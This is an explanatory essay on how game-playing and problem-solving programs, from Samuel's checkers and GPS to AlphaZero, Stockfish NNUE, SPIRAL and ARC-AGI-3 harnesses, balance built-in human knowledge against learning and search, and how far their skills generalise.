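The training times are short because about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games. In chess, AlphaZero scored 64 per cent of the points against Stockfish, a lead of about 100 Elo. The match compared two whole systems, because AlphaZero ran on four of the specialised chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero used far more computation on each position.

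A neural network is occasionally badly wrong about a position, and minimax tends to carry the largest error up the tree. AlphaZero's search suits a neural network better because it averages many evaluations, which partly cancels errors in opposite directions.

The training method generalised across games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Building a strong player of a fourth game would mean describing its rules and board to the program and training a new network from scratch. That is still much less work than spending decades writing and testing evaluation terms.

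### A network fast enough for alpha-beta

Hand-written evaluation remained in use for a while after AlphaZero because most chess players had ordinary processors, on which large networks were slow, and Stockfish's alpha-beta search depended on examining tens of millions of positions a second. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu designed NNUE for computer shogi. It is an "efficiently updatable" neural network small enough to run inside an alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor.

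Most of the network's weights are in its first layer. In the first version of Stockfish's network, each input stood for one combination of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square. With 64 king squares, 10 kinds of other piece (five of each colour) and 64 squares for that piece, there are 40,960 combinations. Only 30 of them apply at the start of a game, one for each piece other than the kings. The first layer holds a list of numbers for each input and adds together the lists for the inputs that apply.

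When a knight moves from f3 to e5, almost all of that sum stays the same. The program subtracts the numbers for a knight on f3 and adds those for a knight on e5, instead of adding up all 30 lists again. A capture takes one more subtraction. A king move takes more work because it changes every combination that involves that king, so the program has to rebuild that king's half of the layer. The later layers are small enough to run in full each time.

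NNUE learned differently from AlphaZero. According to the Stockfish project, the developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions from moderate-depth searches, so it learned to predict in one step what a search would have found. Much of the early training data came from Stockfish's own searches, so the hand-written evaluation helped to train the network that replaced it.

When Stockfish adopted NNUE in August 2020, the developers measured a gain of 92.8 Elo over 60,000 games on one processor thread and 89.5 Elo over 40,000 longer games on eight threads. The new version searched about half as many positions per second as the old one. Halving the old version's speed would have made it much weaker, so the evaluation must have improved by more than the net gain.

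Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports a less favourable outside test, a 600-game tournament on Chess.com between Stockfish 11, Stockfish with NNUE, and Leela Chess Zero (a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero). The NNUE version scored 50 per cent and Stockfish 11 finished only slightly behind, a much smaller gap than a 90-point Elo difference would predict. The tournament used an earlier NNUE version, from before the official merger, and different test conditions. Tests against a program's own predecessor also tend to overstate its gains.

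### The end of the hand-written evaluation

Stockfish kept its classical evaluation function for three years after adopting a neural network in August 2020. It used the network for positions with roughly equal material and the classical function for lopsided ones, where speed mattered more than accuracy. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* puts the gain from combining them this way at around 20 Elo.

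The network then improved, while the classical function did not. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *SF wiki exploration*, the classical evaluation is about 250 Elo weaker than the network, a much larger gap than in 2020.

Stockfish's developers removed the classical evaluation in the summer of 2023. Their note on the change, in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, describes the old function as probably the best of its kind and says it made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code. They had kept it partly because they hoped it might supply further inputs to the network or the search, but this "did not materialize". In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered Stockfish's strength by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) lists a development build, dated 11 July, that includes the change. The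 first official release without the classical evaluation was Stockfish 16.1, in 2024.

The two-point loss shows that a strong chess program no longer needed anyone to maintain the old terms. It does not show that seventy years of chess knowledge had been worth only two points, because by 2023 the network did nearly all the evaluation, and its weights retained whatever the old terms had contributed to its training.

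Stockfish continued to use both accurate and quick evaluation after the change. The developers had suggested that removing the old code might encourage faster, less accurate networks for certain positions. Stockfish 16.1 introduced a second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided.

### Threat inputs and what people still design

Two years later, people were again choosing which features of a chess position the program should consider. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added "Threat Inputs" to its network, which indicate which pieces are under threat. Shannon's 1950 evaluation terms had also included attacks on pieces, but he assigned each attack a value himself. Stockfish's developers supplied only the information and used training to set its weight, much as Tesauro had done in backgammon.

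Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over Stockfish 17. The release combined new inputs to the evaluation network with a refined search, faster code and a new training process that could draw on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero. The developers credit the new inputs with more accurate evaluations, but the release figures do not show how much of the Elo gain came from them.

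A network could in principle compute threats from the positions of the pieces, but a small network has only a fraction of a microsecond to do so, and its designers can supply the threats as inputs instead. Such inputs were less necessary for AlphaZero's much larger network. Designed inputs may therefore be most useful when little computation is available per position.

People have supplied some of the design in every one of these programs.

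| Program | Inputs | Form of the evaluation | Search | What training aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program (1959) | 38 hand-written terms | Weighted sum | Minimax, with hand-set rules for depth | Scores from looking ahead |
| TD-Gammon | Piece locations, then hand-crafted features as well | Small neural network | One or two steps ahead | Later estimates and final results |
| AlphaZero | Piece locations, recent positions, facts about the rules | Deep neural network suited to grids | Monte Carlo tree search | The search's choices and final results |
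| Stockfish 18 | Piece locations and threats | Small, quickly updated neural network | Alpha-beta with many pruning rules | Evaluations of stored positions |

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the least knowledge of any particular game, but they list what they did supply. AlphaZero had the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves and recognise the end of a game. Its inputs and outputs followed the layout of the board. For chess, the inputs included castling rights and the number of times a position had occurred, and the outputs had separate layers for queen-like moves, knight moves and certain pawn promotions. The researchers also set a maximum length for games and matched the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. When they replaced the structured description of moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

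The architecture mattered far more. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games. Residual connections, which let information skip layers, added over 600 Elo compared with the older design. Combining the move and value networks added about 600 more. These choices contained no Go strategy, and residual networks came from image recognition, but people had to find and test them. Self-play improved the network's weights but did not change its architecture.

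### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, who developed the temporal-difference methods behind TD-Gammon, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of growing computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". By his account, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built in their own knowledge of the problem, which was satisfying and helped at first. Their progress then levelled off, and methods based on search or learning overtook theirs as computing got cheaper. Sutton recommends building in only methods of discovery, and leaving out what people have already discovered, including their ideas about space, objects and symmetry.

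Stockfish's removal of its classical evaluation, four years after the essay, fits this account well, as does AlphaZero's result in Go. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did not use the board's symmetry. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, although it had trained on about four times as many games.

The history of computer chess before 2017 fits Sutton's account less neatly. Deep Blue relied on thousands of hand-written features as well as deep search, although Sutton presents its victory as a defeat of human knowledge by search. Chess programs kept improving by combining such features with search for more than twenty years after that match, and developers replaced the features only when a learned evaluation became fast enough to do the same job.

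A deeper objection is that human design moved to another part of the system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this case in *A Better Lesson*, a reply published within days of Sutton's essay. He pointed out that people had built convolution into image-recognition networks to help them recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture, and that choosing a network's architecture also takes human ingenuity. Sutton grants the first point in passing when he says that modern vision systems still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". They therefore disagree partly about what counts as built-in knowledge. Brooks includes the architecture, while Sutton is mainly attacking rules that spell out how people think about a task.

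How far gains generalise depends a good deal on where people put their effort. A bonus for rooks on open files is useful only in chess, while residual networks and AlphaZero's training loop worked in three games. Threat inputs are somewhere in between, because their values are learned in training but they depend on how chess pieces capture. These systems still rely on human design, but much of it has moved into parts that can be used more widely.

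The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems Sutton's lesson applies to. Tesauro had identified one likely limit in 1995. A game program can generate as much experience as its computer allows, because it can simulate the whole game. A program that trades on financial markets may have only a fixed amount of past data, which more computation can analyse more thoroughly but not add to. In such cases, built-in knowledge could remain useful for much longer.

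Language models are a difficult case for the bitter lesson because they combine enormous amounts of computation with human knowledge, which they learn from text that people wrote. Sutton acknowledged both in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the lesson. Earlier that year, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data would take AI only so far. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so current models learn partly from human text and partly from their own attempts.

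## Whether gains on one task carry over to others

DeepMind trained AlphaZero's chess, shogi and Go networks separately, so their success is no evidence that learning one game helps with another. Other researchers have taken what a program learned on one task, applied it to a second and measured the effect. The second tasks range from close variants of the first, such as chess with the pieces shuffled, to distant ones, such as competition mathematics.

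### Chess with the pieces shuffled

In Fischer random chess, the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, which is the same for both sides. In the doubly randomised form, each side has its own random order. The other rules are the same as in ordinary chess, except for an adjustment to castling.

Stockfish's developers added Fischer random positions to the network's training data for version 15.1. The largest gains were in Fischer random chess, with up to 50 Elo in the form where each side's starting pieces are shuffled separately. The new version also improved at ordinary chess, winning about twice as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor.

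The release also included a new network architecture, so the full 50 points cannot be attributed to the data. Frequent draws in ordinary chess may also have compressed the gain there. But the new architecture was used for every form of the game, so the added positions are the most likely reason that the shuffled forms gained most. Training adjusts the weights in Stockfish's first layer only for the combinations of king and piece positions that occur in its data, and shuffled starting positions produce combinations that seldom occur in ordinary games. A very strong chess network therefore probably still benefited from examples of a game with almost the same rules.

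### Moving a network to another board game

An AlphaZero-style network is hard to move between games because its last layers usually have one output for each possible move on a board of fixed size. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, avoided this with a network that applies the same small filters at every point of the board, whatever its size. Their games came from Ludii, which describes more than 500 games in one language, so they could match inputs between games automatically. For example, the weights that process a player's stones in Gomoku could process the same player's stones in Connect6.

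The researchers trained a network on each game for 20 hours. They then had it play 300 matches of a second game against a network trained on that game from scratch. Finally, they trained the transferred network on the second game for 20 hours and repeated the matches.

When only the board size changed, networks often transferred well from a smaller board to a larger one. In Hex, two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. A network trained on a 9×9 board, with no retraining, won every game on a 19×19 board against a network trained on that size. The 19×19 network lost every game on the 9×9 board. Games on a small board are shorter and take less computation, so the 9×9 network had completed much more training in its 20 hours. What it had learned clearly worked on the larger board, but its opponent was also undertrained.

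Reversing the goal hurt performance much more. In misère Hex, the player who connects the two sides loses, and every network trained on ordinary Hex lost all its misère games before retraining. After 20 hours of retraining, the network from the ordinary 11×11 game won 98 per cent of its games against a network trained only on misère. What it had learned about the board in ordinary Hex was apparently still useful under the new goal.

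Results between different games varied even more.

| First game | Second game | Games won without retraining | Games won after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Hasami Shogi | Shogi | 53% | 89% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Gomoku | Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Yavalath | Connect6 | 0% | 43% |
| Diagonal Hex, 9×9 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 100% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 0% |

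Minishogi is shogi on a 5×5 board with fewer kinds of piece, so a network trained on it should do well at the full game. Hasami Shogi has only one kind of piece and shares little with shogi except the board, but the network trained on it still won slightly more than half its shogi games against the network trained on shogi. This suggests that the shogi network had not learned much in 20 hours. The 97 per cent for Minishogi is therefore partly due to a weak opponent.

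The retrained networks also had 40 hours of training in total, against 20 for their opponents. A score above 50 per cent therefore shows that the first game gave the network a useful start, but not that training on it helped more than spending the same time on extra practice at the second game would have. Network size also affected the results. A network moved from Squava to Connect6 won 94 per cent of its games after retraining, but only 41 per cent when Soemers and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of matched width. For Gomoku, matching the widths lowered the result only from 95 to 93 per cent.

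Very low scores are harder to attribute to a lack of training, because the transferred networks practised the second game as much as their opponents did, in addition to their earlier training. In Diagonal Hex, only diagonal neighbours count as connected, whereas in ordinary Hex only direct neighbours do. The network from the 13×13 version of Diagonal Hex lost every game of ordinary 13×13 Hex even after retraining. Its opponent was not especially strong, since the network from the 9×9 version beat it every time. The earlier learning had therefore left the 13×13 network worse off than random starting weights would have. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may be too different, and that the network's estimates of who is winning may transfer badly because some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in ties, which are impossible in Hex.

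### Language models trained on games

Language models do not need this kind of matching, because a single network already handles every task as text. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained several models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting. The model plays both sides, writes out its reasoning before each move, and is rewarded only for the final result.

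One side may have an advantage, such as moving first, so the training program compares each result with a running average for that game and side. If the first player at noughts and crosses has been averaging +0.4, a win counts for about +0.57 and a loss for about −1.33. Training then makes responses that led to better-than-average results more likely.

After 400 training steps, the researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. The game training had included no such problems. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

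| Model | Average score before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

This transfer is between tasks that are much less alike than Gomoku and Connect6. Liu and colleagues also cite ViGaL, a system in which training on visual games improved mathematical reasoning. But the games may have drawn out an ability that the models already had from their original training, rather than adding a new one.

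Several results support this. The three "Base" models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The Llama model, which had been trained to do so, gained 2.0, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned from a reasoning model's output, gained 1.4. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model to 43.4, most of the way to its final score. A three-card game probably teaches little competition mathematics, but it can reward a model for working through the options before answering.

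The base model also had trouble with the basics of playing. It won 17.5 per cent of its games of noughts and crosses against one of Google's Gemini models, while random moves won 24.5 per cent. In Pig Dice, a dice game that none of the models had trained on, it won 0.2 per cent. After training on noughts and crosses, it won 97.6 per cent of its Pig Dice games, the same as an instruction-tuned model with no game training. Much of the gain probably came just from learning to respond properly.

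Liu and colleagues ran controls to test whether any kind of game practice would be enough. Training against an opponent that moved at random made performance collapse. Training against a fixed Gemini model helped at first, but the benefit levelled off as the trained model learned to exploit Gemini and its win rate rose from zero to 62.5 per cent. In self-play the opponent improved at the same pace, and the win rate stayed just above 50 per cent. These controls show that a well-matched opponent matters, but such an opponent could be drawing out a skill the model already had rather than teaching it a new one.

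Comparing models trained on different games is more informative, because they all had the same chance to learn good answering habits. The poker model won 91.7 per cent of its Pig Dice games against the other two models, which fits, since both games are about weighing odds. The noughts-and-crosses model won 56 per cent at Snake, and the negotiation model won 55.8 per cent at a game of deception. Something specific to each game therefore seems to have carried over to similar games, although the advantage was small in two of the three cases.

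The researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Calculation of expected values appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. These figures are consistent with a habit carrying over from poker to mathematics, but they do not establish that the model learned it from poker. There is stronger evidence that written reasoning was important. In a failed version of the training that lacked separate averages for each side, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and their mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

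One way to separate new skills from old ones is to give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64. If training raises the rate to 50 per cent, the model has become more reliable at something it could already do. Liu and colleagues report average accuracy, which rises whether a model learns a new skill or becomes more reliable at an old one. On their evidence, most of the gain in mathematics seems to come from using existing abilities more reliably. Such a gain is valuable, but the original training limits how far it can go, and the researchers did find that improvement levelled off in longer runs.

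### Skill and generality

In all these experiments, the final score depends on what the system had before the test. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that accounts for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It measures how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how far the tasks require it to generalise.

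Skill alone is a poor guide to generality because developers can produce it by supplying either priors or experience. Deep Blue's developers gave it thousands of chess features, and AlphaZero's had it play 44 million games against itself. Both programs would have played superb chess whether or not they could learn anything else, so their play is weak evidence that they could. A program that reached the same strength after a hundred games, with no chess knowledge built in, would be much stronger evidence of generality.

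*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical discussion in dialogue form, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet's point about evidence does not depend on whether that doubt is right.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles meant to be new to whoever attempts them. Keeping them new has proved difficult. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of numbers from an earlier benchmark without being told which number stood for which colour. Its reasoning used the correct colours anyway, so it had very probably seen similar puzzles in training. The Foundation points out that a developer can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results millions of times, so that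 the model needs to generalise much less on the real test.

### Scaffolding and ARC-AGI-3

The Foundation's third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. To keep the games distinct, the designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

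The score for each level depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The formula squares the ratio of the human baseline's actions to the program's, so a program that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Squaring heavily penalises programs that try everything until something works. The formula also caps the credit for beating the human.

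Developers can raise a language model's score without changing the model by building scaffolding, also called a harness, which is the code around the model that controls its inputs, memory and tools. At the extreme, scaffolding can supply all the skill. For example, the Foundation published a program that scores 100 per cent on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human moves. The Foundation also warns of a less obvious problem, in which a system contains strategies that work throughout ARC-AGI-3 but nowhere else.

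To test how well scaffolding carries over, the Foundation hired researchers to build general setups around three public games. It then tried those setups on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Results were sharply divided. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 without a setup from Duke University and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 with or without the setup.

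The Foundation concluded that performance on games the designers had seen does not carry over to unseen ones. That is too strong, because the Duke setup also helped on TR87, which was not one of the three target games. The setup lets the model write Python code to search its record of past moves, which could help in many games. The gains carried over strongly to some games and not at all to others, and nobody could have predicted which from the three original games.

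Hand-built exploration rules also worked on more than one game. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that keeps a map of the states it has visited and decides which actions to try next, without any learning. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels across six preview games and came third on the private leaderboard, well ahead of the best language models of the time. The map works for any game with distinct states and a short list of actions. Such a program could still be too specialised to count as general by the Foundation's standard, because ARC-AGI-3 was designed around that format.

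By the summer of 2026, the argument had shifted to memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the official setup. The Decoder reported that this setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping that reasoning and condensing old material when the record grew too long. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison required a common setup without company-specific features.

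It later began reporting both conditions. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the "provider adapter" uses the model developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on private games for a model released in September 2026.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
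| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored about 30 points lower without the adapter.

The adapter contains no strategy for any game, so the 30-point gap does not mean that OpenAI supplied the answers. The adapter lets the model remember its earlier reasoning, which is useful in almost any long task. That is why it helped across the whole private set, whereas the Duke setup had helped with only some games. But the score measures the model and its memory system together. It also does not show how much the model practised on similar games in training, which is the other way to gain skill that Chollet described. ARC Prize considers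 the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much of the real world lacks.

Scores on the public games are even weaker evidence, because anyone building a setup can study those games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a method that sounds general, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happened in the game and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent, but the researchers reran games with low scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

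The contest on hidden games tests similar ideas better. Tufa Labs won its first milestone prize, which ARC Prize announced in mid-2026, using a small open model that writes and runs Python, much like the Duke setup. Faisal reports that the same team won the final contest with 72.56 per cent. Another entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Its agents test guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, not to any single component.

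In these systems, people supply a way of investigating games, and the model works out the details of each game. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with a setup that let it execute its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added one for combat, another to predict the guards' patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Those programs were as specific to their game as Shannon's pawn terms were to chess, but the model could write new ones when the game changed.

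## Heuristics for many domains and what generality costs

Since the 1950s, researchers have also tried to design methods that are general from the start, each meant to work on any task someone can describe. Several of these methods apply very widely, but they usually need far more search than a program written for one task. People often cite a 1997 theorem as proof that this extra search is unavoidable.

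### The General Problem Solver

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems in propositional logic and could do nothing else. The following year they began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which kept the procedure for solving problems separate from the description of any particular task. According to Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, they took its main technique, means-ends analysis, from studies of people who talked aloud while solving logic problems. GPS repeats three steps:

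1. Compare the current state with the goal and list the differences.
2. Pick the operator (a permitted action) that best reduces the most important difference.
3. If that operator cannot be used yet, treat the obstacle as a new problem and start again from step 1.

Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of someone at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The most important difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, so GPS picks a flight. The traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so GPS tries to solve these new problems in the same way.

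None of the three steps mentions travel, but GPS can only pick a flight if someone has listed flights among the operators and connected them with long distances. UT Austin's course notes, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, list this table of connections as one of the program's components. People had to supply the operators and connections for each new area.

They also had to choose how to describe the problem, and that choice could determine how hard it was to solve. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5. A program that can only assign digits and check the sum has nine digits left to try for R. But the rightmost column is 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries into the next column, where L + L + 1 gives R, so R is odd. In the leftmost column, 5 + G gives R, perhaps with a carry, so R is also greater than 5. That leaves 7 and 9. A program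 can reason this way only if its states include carries and whether a digit is odd or even, and in GPS the programmer decided what the states included.

### Weak methods

Newell gave a broader account of problem-solving methods in a 1969 article, "Heuristic Programming: Ill-Structured Problems", which NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980) reprints. In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Bennett and Dietterich say the article's main goal was to work out how a method's generality (the range of problems it applies to) relates to its power (how efficiently it solves them). Weak methods, such as hill-climbing and means-ends analysis, need little knowledge of the task, so they apply widely but give little help on any one problem. The simplest is generate-and-test, which produces candidate solutions and checks each one.

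Bennett and Dietterich's standard example of a problem for generate-and-test is a well-designed combination safe. If the lock has three dials with 100 numbers each, there are a million combinations, and a burglar can do no better than try them one by one. If the lock is badly made and clicks when a dial reaches the right number, the burglar can set one dial at a time and needs at most 300 tries. Listening for clicks is far more powerful than blind trial, but it works only on locks that click.

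Bennett and Dietterich argue that a method gains power when knowledge moves from the test into the generator. To solve x + 3 = 10, a program could generate whole numbers and test each one. The same generator would also solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with a different test. If the program instead rearranges the first equation to x = 10 − 3, it generates only 7 and needs no test, but that generator cannot solve the second equation. They derived several familiar weak methods from generate-and-test in this way, although some derivations also needed other changes.

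An experiment with Soar, a general problem-solving system that falls back on weak methods when it has nothing better, quantifies the trade-off. In *SOAR*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom describe using it to configure a small computer order by working out where the cabinets, boxes and modules should go. An expert system called R1 already did this job with a large store of specialised knowledge.

| Version of Soar | Total rules | Decision cycles needed |
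|---|---|---|
| No task-specific guidance for the search | 232 | 1,731 |
| Two guiding rules added | 234 | 243 |
| Eight more guiding rules added | 242 | 150 |

The first two rules removed 86 per cent of the work on this order. They are no use outside computer configuration, but adding them did not make Soar less general, because it still searched whenever no rule settled a choice. The trade-off between power and generality therefore applies to individual methods. A system can partly avoid it by using strong methods where they are available and a weak method elsewhere, though someone or something still has to supply the strong ones. Laird and Newell suggest in *A Universal Weak Method* that weak methods may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems.

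Soar could produce some of its own heuristics. When its search settled a choice, it stored the result as a new rule, called a chunk. On one eight puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order, it examined 20 states without learning, 15 when it learned along the way and 10 on a second attempt. When it had learned on a different eight puzzle instead, it examined 16 states on this one, so some of what it had learned transferred. But the chunks summarised searches that relied on an imperfect hand-written scoring function, and they preserved its mistakes.

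### A heuristic from any problem description

GPS needed a person to connect differences with operators. Later planners (programs that find a sequence of actions leading to a goal) could calculate their heuristics from the problem description itself. Such a heuristic is domain-independent because the calculation is the same whether the problem involves trucks, lifts or satellites.

The best-known heuristic that works across many domains comes from Hoffmann and Nebel's *The FF Planning System*. FF receives the initial facts, the facts the goal requires, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions and lists the facts it adds and deletes. Driving from A to B, for example, requires the truck to be at A, adds "truck at B" and deletes "truck at A". FF estimates the distance to the goal by solving an easier, "relaxed" problem in which actions never delete facts.

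Suppose a truck at A must deliver a package from A to B and return. The real plan takes four steps: load, drive to B, unload and drive back. In the relaxed problem, FF first works forwards, adding everything each round of actions makes possible.

| Round | Facts added | Actions that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Truck at A, package at A | Load at A, drive to B |
| 1 | Package in truck, truck at B | Unload at A, unload at B, drive to A |
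| 2 | Package at B | – |

After round 2, both parts of the goal hold. FF then works backwards to find which actions it needed. To reach B, the package must be unloaded there, so the package must be in the truck and the truck must be at B. Those two conditions require loading and driving. "Truck at A" was true at the start and nothing has deleted it, so it needs no action. The relaxed plan has three steps, so FF's estimate is 3.

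The estimate misses the return journey because the truck counts as being at A and B at the same time. It is still useful, because a search mainly uses it to find which option is closest to the goal.

| Situation | Steps really needed | FF's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 |
| Package loaded, truck still at A | 3 | 2 |
| Truck at B, package left behind at A | 5 | 3 |
| Truck at B with the package inside | 2 | 2 |
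| Package delivered, truck at B | 1 | 1 |
| Package delivered, truck back at A | 0 | 0 |

At the start, loading the package gives an estimate of 2 and driving off without it gives 3, so the planner loads first. The next correct step, driving to B, leaves the estimate at 2, so plain hill-climbing might stall there. FF combines hill-climbing with systematic search, so it can look further ahead until it finds a state with a lower estimate, in this case the state after unloading.

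The error can be much larger. In *Planning, Part II*, Koehler and Torralba (2019) work through a tour of five Australian cities that starts and ends in Sydney. The real plan takes eight drives and the relaxed plan four, because returning to a city already visited takes no drive in the relaxed problem. They also explain that FF doesn't look for the shortest relaxed plan because finding it is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The shortest relaxed plan would never overestimate the real distance, since every real plan also works in the relaxed problem. Finding some relaxed plan is quick, because each round must add at least one new fact and the number of facts is limited. FF therefore accepts a relaxed plan that may be longer than the shortest one, so its estimate can exceed the real distance.

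Ignoring deletions is most misleading when a mistake is permanent. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. In the relaxed problem, the box also remains everywhere it has been, so the player can never get stuck. The relaxation also gives a vehicle unlimited fuel, because driving doesn't reduce the fuel level.

Many planning problems are easier to search than Sokoban. Koehler and Torralba report a proof by Hoffmann (2005) that in many standard test domains, the ideal version of the heuristic has no local minima where a search could get stuck. FF was the most successful automatic planner at a 2000 competition. Hoffmann credits heuristics that ignore deletions with letting planners solve far larger problems than earlier domain-independent planners could.

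Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, still treat FF as a strong baseline for planning heuristics evolved by language models. They also note that neural networks trained on solved planning tasks mostly generalise within one domain, and that networks covering several domains remain rare. FF, a hand-engineered heuristic, has therefore been more general than most learned planning heuristics. Its designers relied on a regularity in how people describe actions, which is found in many domains, unlike the regularities behind Shannon's chess terms.

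### Playing a game from its rules

General game playing extends the idea to games. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) describes a competition in which programs receive the rules of a game, written in a logical language, only shortly before play begins. Programmers do not know which games will come up, so they cannot write evaluation terms for those games, and the program has to build its own.

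One way is to start from the rule that defines winning. Fluxplayer, Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher's 2006 winner, measures how close a position comes to satisfying that rule. In a simplified version for noughts and crosses, each condition counts as 0.9 if it holds and 0.1 if it fails, and the program multiplies the values of the three conditions for a winning line. A line with two crosses scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and a line with one cross scores 0.009. The program therefore rates positions with two in a row more highly, even though it has no heuristic written specifically for noughts and crosses.

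This simple version also gives 0.081 to a line with two crosses and a nought, although that line can never win. The condition "the third square holds a cross" is false whether the square is empty or blocked, so the program has to search ahead to tell the two cases apart. Chess is much harder to score this way because its rules define checkmate but give no indication that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

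Jim Clune's Cluneplayer, which won in 2005, searched a game's rules for quantities that might be useful, such as the number of pieces on each side. It then used sample play to check whether each quantity was related to the result and reasonably stable from move to move. This automated part of what Shannon and his successors did by hand.

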